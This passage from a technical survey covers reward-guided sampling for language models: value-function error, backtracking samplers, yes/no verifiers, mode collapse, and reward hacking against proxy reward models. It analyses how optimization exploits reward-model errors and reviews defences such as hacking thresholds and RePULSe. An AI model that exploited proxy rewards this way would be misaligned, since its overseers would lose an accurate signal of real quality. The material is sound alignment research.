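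Suppose V̂ is 10% too high whenever the text ends in a, and exact otherwise. The sampler then picks a with probability 1.1 / 2.1 = 52.4%. No value is off by more than 10%, but the same error affects the choice of every letter. A text of 100 letters has on average 2.4 too many a's, well below the standard deviation of about 5. At 1,000 letters, the average excess is 24 and the standard deviation is about 16.

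| Text length | Total variation distance from the target |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 |

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance grows at least in proportion to the error times the square root of the length, until it reaches its maximum. Zhu and Lu's upper bound for the same kind of sampler is 2Tε, where ε is the Bellman error, so the bound is uninformative once ε exceeds 1/(2T).

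An estimate can also be accurate but come too late to use. In another of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, the base model writes random 0s and 1s, and the reward multiplies the probability of a 1 by e relative to a 0, so the target has 73% ones. Suppose V̂ always gives the correct value of the text without its last token. Both possible next tokens then get the same value, and the sampler writes 50% ones, like the base model. The effect of a token appears in V̂ one step later, when this sampler can no longer change that token.

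Errors don't compound if V̂ is the exact value function for some other potential. The sampler then draws exactly from that potential's target distribution, whose distance from the intended one doesn't grow with length beyond the error in V̂ itself. A network trained by regression on finished texts usually isn't consistent between steps in this way. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest this may explain why implicitly defined value functions, which are always consistent, have seemed to guide generation better than separately trained ones.

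### Backtracking as a random walk

VGB, Rohatgi and colleagues' sampler, can delete tokens as well as add them. It treats all partial and finished texts as a tree in which each text's parent is the same text without its last token. From the current text, the walk chooses between

- adding token v, with weight p0(v, given the text) × V̂(text with v)
- deleting the last token, with weight V̂(current text)

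At every step it also stays in place with probability 1/2, which is required for the convergence proof. The idea generalizes a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling the solutions of counting problems.

This walk visits finished texts in the right proportions even if V̂ is wrong for unfinished ones. If we give each link between a text and its parent the weight p0(text) × V̂(text), the rule above always chooses among the current text's links in proportion to their weights. In the long run, the walk therefore visits each text in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished text s has only one link, with weight p0(s) × φ(s), which is the unnormalized target.

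In the toy case, suppose again that V̂ gives y a value of 3 instead of 5. A one-way sampler starts with y 43% of the time. At y, VGB deletes y with weight 3, adds 1 with weight 0.75 × 4 = 3 and adds 2 with weight 0.25 × 8 = 2, so when it moves, it goes back 37.5% of the time. In the long run, 28% of its visits are to finished texts, and 55.6% of those start with y. The error in V̂ changes how long the walk takes but not this proportion.

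The proof requires the exact potential of finished texts. If V̂ is within a constant factor of the true value everywhere, the walk needs on the order of H² steps. It may also stop at an unfinished text, and the sampler then has to restart, up to about H times. This brings the total to H³, which a known modification reduces to H². For a text of 1,000 tokens, H² is a million steps, which must run one after another. With blocks of 50 tokens, H is 20 and H² is 400, but choosing a block takes more computation than choosing a token. For a V̂ that is accurate only on average, Rohatgi and colleagues prove the weaker result that VGB gives most of the target's texts a reasonable probability after on the order of H^5 steps.

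Golowich and colleagues show that SMC with their rejection loop matches the stronger guarantee with about the same total work, and it can run the model calls in H parallel rounds.

Zhu and Lu analyze another way of correcting a one-way sampler. Their method drafts a whole text, drawing several candidates at each step and picking one in proportion to V̂. A Metropolis–Hastings test then determines whether the draft replaces the previous one. The sampler records the candidates it drew, so the test is exact even though the drafts are biased. Their bound on compute grows as T³ × log(1/δ), compared with T²/δ for SMC. Reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the SMC bound by 100 and this one by only about 3, so the chain is better for long searches where accuracy matters more than waiting time.

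### VGB in experiments

Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB mainly with the one-way sampler, on small tasks where they could measure some aspect of the distribution. For speed, their implementation stops at the first finished text, and they acknowledge that this can bias the output.

In the a, b, c task with a trained value function, VGB had a lower KL divergence from the target, and its advantage grew with length. In a task where the value was hard to learn at many positions but easy at later ones, VGB needed less time than the one-way sampler to find a valid text. Going back helps there because a mistake often shows up in V̂ only after the sampler has made it.

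They also trained a small transformer to write balanced brackets and had it continue prefixes that were rare in its training data. When all methods were allowed about the same number of model calls, no setting of block best-of-N or block rejection sampling, which try several candidates for each block, beat VGB on both accuracy and diversity.

The results with pretrained language models were weaker. Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, with the true reward available at the end. The error in VGB's distribution of test-case lengths was 69.8, against 92.2 for the one-way sampler. The two were about equal on the types of objects in the test cases and the share of distinct outputs.

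One task, writing a 32-token sentence without the letter "e", used no trained value function. V̂ was zero for any text containing an "e" and otherwise rose by a constant factor with each token. With this V̂, the one-way sampler is ordinary token masking. VGB's sentences were more coherent according to GPT-4o-mini, across a wide range of settings for the constant. Rohatgi and colleagues state that these benefits largely require extra computation. None of the language-model tasks measures distance from the full target.

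### Verifiers that answer yes or no

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler guide, which indicates only whether the current partial text is the start of some valid text. The paper counts calls to the base model.

Suppose the model writes D fair coin flips and the only valid text is all zeros. Rejection sampling needs 2^D drafts of D tokens on average. With a perfect verifier, the sampler can redraw each token until the verifier accepts it, which takes 2D calls on average. For D = 20, that is about 21 million calls for rejection sampling and 40 with the verifier. In another task, any method without a verifier needs at least 2^(D−1) calls, because the model's behavior on long texts depends on a hidden string that the method has to guess.

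Redrawing each token until a yes/no verifier accepts it amounts to token masking, so it has the same bias and doesn't produce the target distribution, even if the verifier is perfect.

Botta and colleagues' backtracking method aims to produce valid texts and doesn't try to match the target distribution. When a trained verifier rejects the current text, the method erases the last B tokens, rewrites them with the model's most likely token at each step, and then continues sampling. It can do this at most Q times. The rewriting is greedy because errors tend to follow unusual prefixes, and likely tokens make the text more typical.

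Ordinary sampling correctly completed 33% of 441 bracket-sequence openings at which the model had made a mistake, and backtracking up to four times by six tokens completed 92%. On 10,000 new openings, which weren't selected for being difficult, backtracking by four tokens reduced errors from 240 to 179. These figures are for nucleus sampling, which leaves out the least likely tokens. Without it, errors fell from 462 to 200.

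They then asked the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model to write 800 test cases for a function that appends an item to a list. The score is the share of requested cases that were both correct and distinct, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary sampling | 0.660 | 0.042 |
| Backtracking with a random verifier | 0.663 | 0.027 |
| Best of two candidates per block | 0.684 | 0.038 |
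| Backtracking with the trained verifier | 0.714 | 0.011 |
| Backtracking with a perfect verifier | 0.719 | 0.022 |

The gain over ordinary sampling is 5.4 points, only slightly more than the combined standard error, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The random verifier's score suggests that any gain comes from knowing when to backtrack. The trained verifier was a single linear layer on CodeLlama's internal vectors and scored nearly as well as the perfect one, which leaves little room for a better verifier to help on this task. Backtracking further, by erasing ten tokens at a time, lowered the score to 0.622. Botta and colleagues suggest that each rewrite gives an imperfect model another chance to make a mistake.

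## Reward strength, diversity and reward hacking

The earlier sections mostly took the reward strength β as given. β controls how far the target distribution can move from the base model, and so how much damage a flawed reward can do.

### What a higher β buys

With φ = exp(β × r), the mean reward under the target is the derivative of log Z with respect to β:

mean reward = (sum over s of p0(s) × exp(β × r(s)) × r(s)) / Z

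Differentiating once more gives the rate at which the mean reward changes with β:

average of r² − (average of r)² = variance of the reward under the target

An exact sampler's mean reward changes with β at a rate equal to the variance of the reward. A variance is never negative, so the mean reward never falls as β rises. The KL divergence from the base model, KL(target, p0), equals β × mean reward − log Z and rises at a rate of β × variance. At strength β, a small increase in KL therefore raises the mean reward by 1/β times as much.

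The table shows this for the two-token example. The last column is the exponential of the entropy, which would be 4 if all four texts were equally likely.

| β | Mean reward | KL from the base model | Reward variance | Effective number of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.41 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.26 | 0.45 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 2.36 | 0.08 | 1.6 |

Diversity first rises with β, because the base model favors the x texts and a moderate reward evens out the distribution. It falls once y2 starts to dominate. The right diversity score therefore depends on β.

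If the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the reward variance stays at σ² for every β. The reward gain is then β × σ² and the KL is β² × σ² / 2, so the gain equals σ × √(2 × KL). This is the square-root pattern that Korbak and colleagues said their Bayesian view didn't explain. The formula holds for exact targets, and a model may not follow it during training.

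*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-penalized optimum gives a nonzero probability to everything the base model can produce, but that probability can be tiny. At β = 10, only about one in 67 million texts from the toy target starts with x. The proof therefore doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Answers with equal rewards can also have unequal probabilities, because the target keeps the base model's proportions among them.

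### Why maximizing average reward collapses

Without a KL penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-reward texts. If several answers tie for the highest reward, any split of the probability among them is optimal. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) explains why training still tends to converge on one.

They simplify the model to a list of outcomes, each with an adjustable score z, and make each outcome's probability proportional to e^z. Gradient ascent on the average reward then changes the score of outcome i at the rate

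p(i) × (r(i) − average reward)

The factor p(i) appears because training samples each outcome with probability p(i). If two outcomes are equally good, the more common one therefore gets the larger update, which makes it even more common.

Suppose A and B are both correct, with probabilities of 30% and 20%, and the other 50% of answers are wrong. Solving the equations shows how the split between A and B changes as the wrong answers disappear:

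| Wrong answers | A's share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 16% | 67% |
| 3.8% | 75% |
| 0.17% | 91% |

With a KL penalty, the target keeps A's share at 60% for any β.

The abstract claims more than the theorem supports. It describes exponential divergence regardless of entropy regularization, but in this example the updates shrink as the wrong answers disappear, so the ratio of A to B eventually grows only as the square root of training time. If every outcome has the same reward, the expected updates are all zero. The proof also covers only the objective without a penalty. With a KL or entropy penalty, the optimum is no longer a collapsed distribution.

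Their remedy is to divide each reward by the outcome's frequency among the answers sampled for the same prompt. This cancels p(i), so the model converges to a distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In effect, the method minimizes a forward KL to that distribution. In the example, A and B would each make up half of the correct answers, whatever the base model preferred. This target differs from the one in the rest of the report, unless a KL penalty pulls it back toward the base model.

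The correction works only for outcomes that show up in the sample. With 16 answers per prompt, an outcome with probability 0.001 appears in about 1.6% of groups, so its average update is still roughly proportional to its probability.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each question has a known, finite set of valid answers. Each trained model's score is the percentage of valid answers it found under the same sampling budget.

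| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| GRPO with inverse scaling | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

Because the full list of answers is known, this measures coverage more directly than embedding distance or a judge's diversity rating. The causal-graph figure is the best of 15 settings tried, which ranged from 17.6% to 43.9%. The paper did not compare the models with an exact sampler of the KL-penalized target, so the table doesn't show whether GRPO missed its target or the target itself gave most valid answers very little probability.

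### How the base model limits exploitation

Reward models make mistakes, which this report has ignored so far, and optimization tends to produce texts that these models score too highly. Reward hacking means getting a high score on the measured reward, called the proxy, without the quality that the proxy stands for.

The target offers some protection against reward hacking because it weights each text by its probability under the base model as well as by its reward. Suppose the base model writes a nonsense text once in a million samples, and the reward model scores it 10 points above everything else. A pure reward maximizer always returns it. Under the target, its odds against all other texts are 10^−6 × e^(10β), so it makes up 2.2% of outputs at β = 1 and 99.8% at β = 2. The odds are even at β = log(10^6) / 10 ≈ 1.4. In general, an exploit makes up most outputs when β times its reward advantage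 exceeds the negative logarithm of its probability under the base model.

How well the base model protects against reward hacking therefore depends on how fast extreme rewards become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as the true quality plus an error. It studies the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0.

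"Catastrophic Goodhart" (Kwa et al., 2024) proves that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the base model arbitrarily close to zero. The proof moves a small amount of probability to texts with extremely high rewards. Suppose the probability that a base-model text has reward above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. If a policy produces texts with rewards above 10,000 once in 1,000 samples and otherwise copies the base model, the average reward rises by about 15 and the KL is only 0.02. If it instead produces texts with rewards above one million once in 100,000 samples, the gain is the same and the KL falls to 0.0003. Nearly all outputs are unchanged, so the average true quality barely improves.

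If the probability is instead e^(−x), which is light-tailed, the same one-in-a-thousand policy gains about 10 points of reward at a KL of about 10. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the true quality of the KL-penalized optimum grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

Heavy tails are worse for an exact sampler, because Z is infinite for every β above zero and the target doesn't exist. A real reward model scores a finite number of possible texts, so Z is finite, but the target still isn't safe. In the 1/x³ example, suppose the reward model clips every reward above 100 to 100. One base-model text in a million then has the maximum reward. At β = 1 each of these texts has a weight of e^100, or about 10^43, so together they make up nearly all of the target.

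Kwa and colleagues argue that holding the KL fixed during training may not help, because a policy can raise its average reward by making rare exploits more extreme instead of improving ordinary answers. Bounded rewards avoid this problem, but clipping can distort a reward that is legitimately heavy-tailed, such as trading profit.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, based on language models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, the larger model's rewards looked approximately normal, which is light-tailed. Evidence from random token sequences was less clear for that model. They then searched for high-reward token sequences. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the base model assigned it a log probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02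 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13 from the base model.

This is reassuring about the heavy-tailed failure, but only for two models and one search method. It doesn't explain why optimizing against learned reward models lowers true quality, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error depends on quality. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward has an error only when quality is between −1 and 1. Selecting for ever higher rewards then selects for errors, so average quality stays bounded. They give the limit as 0, though I calculate it as 1. Either way, a light-tailed error that averages zero at every level of quality doesn't guarantee good results.

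### The hacking threshold

The calculation for mean reward works for any other quantity. If v is a text's true quality, the derivative of the average of v under the target with respect to β is the covariance of v and the proxy reward r under the target. Raising β therefore increases average true quality as long as v and r are positively correlated among the texts that the sampler currently produces.

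Suppose y2 in the toy example has a true quality of 0, while the other three texts each have a quality equal to their reward. At β = 0, 1, 2 and 4, the average quality is 0.21, 0.46, 0.52 and 0.22, although the average proxy reward keeps rising. The average quality peaks at 0.54 when β is about 1.67, where the covariance is zero.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this point the hacking threshold. They study three ways of choosing among drafts from the base model:

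- Best-of-n returns the draft with the highest reward.
- Soft best-of-n picks a draft with probability proportional to exp(λ × r), which is importance sampling from the base model with λ in the role of β.
- Best-of-Poisson is best-of-n with a random number of drafts, equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution.

The theory for Best-of-Poisson defines a text's reward as its percentile among the base model's outputs, so rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. Under this definition, Best-of-Poisson comes within a KL divergence of 0.007 of the exact target with the same average reward. Using percentiles also removes heavy tails. With λ = 10, the exact target can make a text at most about ten times as likely as it is under the base model, so the probability of the one-in-a-million nonsense would stay below about one in 100,000.

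According to the paper's main theorem, as a method optimizes the proxy more strongly, the average true reward either rises steadily, falls steadily, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Only a rise followed by a fall meets the paper's definition of reward hacking, so hacking isn't inevitable for every proxy, despite the theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking".

The theorem is also too broad as stated, since it allows any bounded true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for texts between the 50th and 95th percentiles of the proxy and for texts above the 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward is 0.76 for best-of-4, 0.10 for best-of-100 and 0.63 for best-of-1,000, so it changes direction twice. The average changes direction at most once if the true reward does so at most once as the proxy percentile rises.

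Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm finds the threshold from a set of texts scored by both the proxy and a more trustworthy judge. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves for the point where the true reward stops changing. The judge is needed only for this calibration, but its accuracy limits the accuracy of the threshold.

In their synthetic test, a 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 60,000 responses to one prompt. The proxy was correct except on the top-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. Even when the proxy was wrong on only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n with about 50 or more drafts. In a more realistic test, they trained 44-million-parameter proxies on preferences from a larger reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward. With some proxies, true reward rose and then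 fell, and tuning found the peak. When a proxy was wrong throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

### Adjusting the base model as well as the reward

Lowering β is the only protection when the base model's weight is fixed. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, adjust both weights, using the target

target(s) ∝ p0(s)^α × exp(β × r(s))

Setting α = 1 gives the usual target, and setting β = 0 gives the power distribution from the section on reasoning. A larger α makes unlikely texts even less likely, which suppresses both rare exploits and rare good answers. Both weights can be negative. The algorithm draws several answers to each calibration question, scores them by the true reward, and adjusts the weights by gradient ascent on the average score.

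Their first test used multiple-choice science questions with images, where each answer is a single letter and the sampler can compute the target exactly. The base model answered 63.4% correctly when sampled and 66.1% when it always chose its most likely answer. The proxy was synthetic, so Wang and colleagues could set its accuracy. With weights calibrated on 200 questions, the combination generally did at least as well as either model alone. When the proxy's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing, the best β was negative because the proxy's choice of an answer was evidence against it. Keeping β at zero or above, with α = 1, removed such a proxy's influence.

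The second test pooled four small language models on grade-school math. One model wrote up to 200 candidate answers, and all four scored them by average log probability per token. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Model that writes the answers | One sample | Calibrated sampling | Highest calibrated score | Top best-of-n baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 59.4 |
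| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 76.1 | 76.9 | 75.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 84.5 |

Calibrated sampling beat the top best-of-n baseline by at most a point, and did slightly worse with the strongest model. Some calibrated weights were as high as 35, which makes the sampling nearly deterministic. The weights can grow this large because calibration maximizes average accuracy, which does not reward keeping several kinds of correct answer. Wang and colleagues note that the best weights can be infinite, and their algorithm can penalize large weights to prevent this.

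### A poor sampler or the wrong target

Bad outputs come from either a poor sampler or a wrong target (see the first section). More particles or better training bring a sampler closer to its target, which helps if the sampler is at fault but makes the outputs worse if the target is wrong.

This effect can be large. At β = 2, the one-in-a-million nonsense makes up 99.8% of the target, but importance sampling with 64 drafts from the base model returns it at most 64 times in a million, because it can't return a text that none of the drafts contains. With a million drafts, it returns the nonsense about 63% of the time. Adding drafts makes the sampler more accurate, and therefore more likely to reproduce the reward model's mistake. The limit of 64 in a million applies only when the drafts come straight from the base model. Resampling and learned proposals can both concentrate on an exploit much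 faster.

A developer can check whether the target is wrong by increasing the number of particles while a trusted judge scores some of the outputs. If the proxy reward rises and the judge's scores fall, the target is wrong. This fault probably affected the arithmetic comparison with PPO, because the reward there favored a useless repetition over correct working. The diversity ratings for FlowRL and the pass@k curves for Power-SMC can't distinguish the two faults, because neither measure compares the outputs with the target.

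### Sampling bad outputs to train against them

The same methods can search for a model's failures. In ordinary RL, the average update to a text is proportional to its probability, which causes the collapse described earlier. As training makes bad outputs rarer, it also samples them less often, so it eventually does little to reduce their probability further. If a prompt leads to a bad reply once in 100,000 times, 1,000 sampled replies include a bad one only about 1% of the time.

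Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, sample those outputs on purpose. Their method, RePULSe, reverses the sign of the reward:

target(s) ∝ q(s) × exp(−β × r(s))

Here q is the model in training, not the fixed base model, so the target shifts toward whatever bad outputs the model is still likely to produce. A second model learns to propose texts from this target, using a version of contrastive twist learning, and importance weights correct for the mismatch between its proposals and the target. Each training step then combines the usual RL update with one that lowers the probability of the sampled bad outputs. The second model is trained on the forward KL so that it finds as many kinds of failure as possible.

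The first experiment used two-token outputs, for which the total probability of a list of bad words could be computed exactly. Standard RL lowered this probability quickly and then leveled off, while RePULSe kept lowering it with nearly the same average reward. Later experiments trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters to write up to 20 and 100 tokens. When bad outputs were rare, RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between their frequency and the KL-penalized reward, despite updating the model half as often for the same number of samples. It also seemed to make the models more resistant to automatically optimized attacks, though that test covered only ten prompts.

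RePULSe's advantage depended on training close to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, which need longer training, it did much worse than baselines that made twice as many passes over the data. The proposal also has little to learn from when the model rarely fails. Because the proposal is itself a model trained to produce bad outputs, it could cause harm if someone stole or released it.

RePULSe also relies on the reward model to identify bad outputs. It samples texts with low proxy reward, so it won't find reward hacks, which have high proxy reward.
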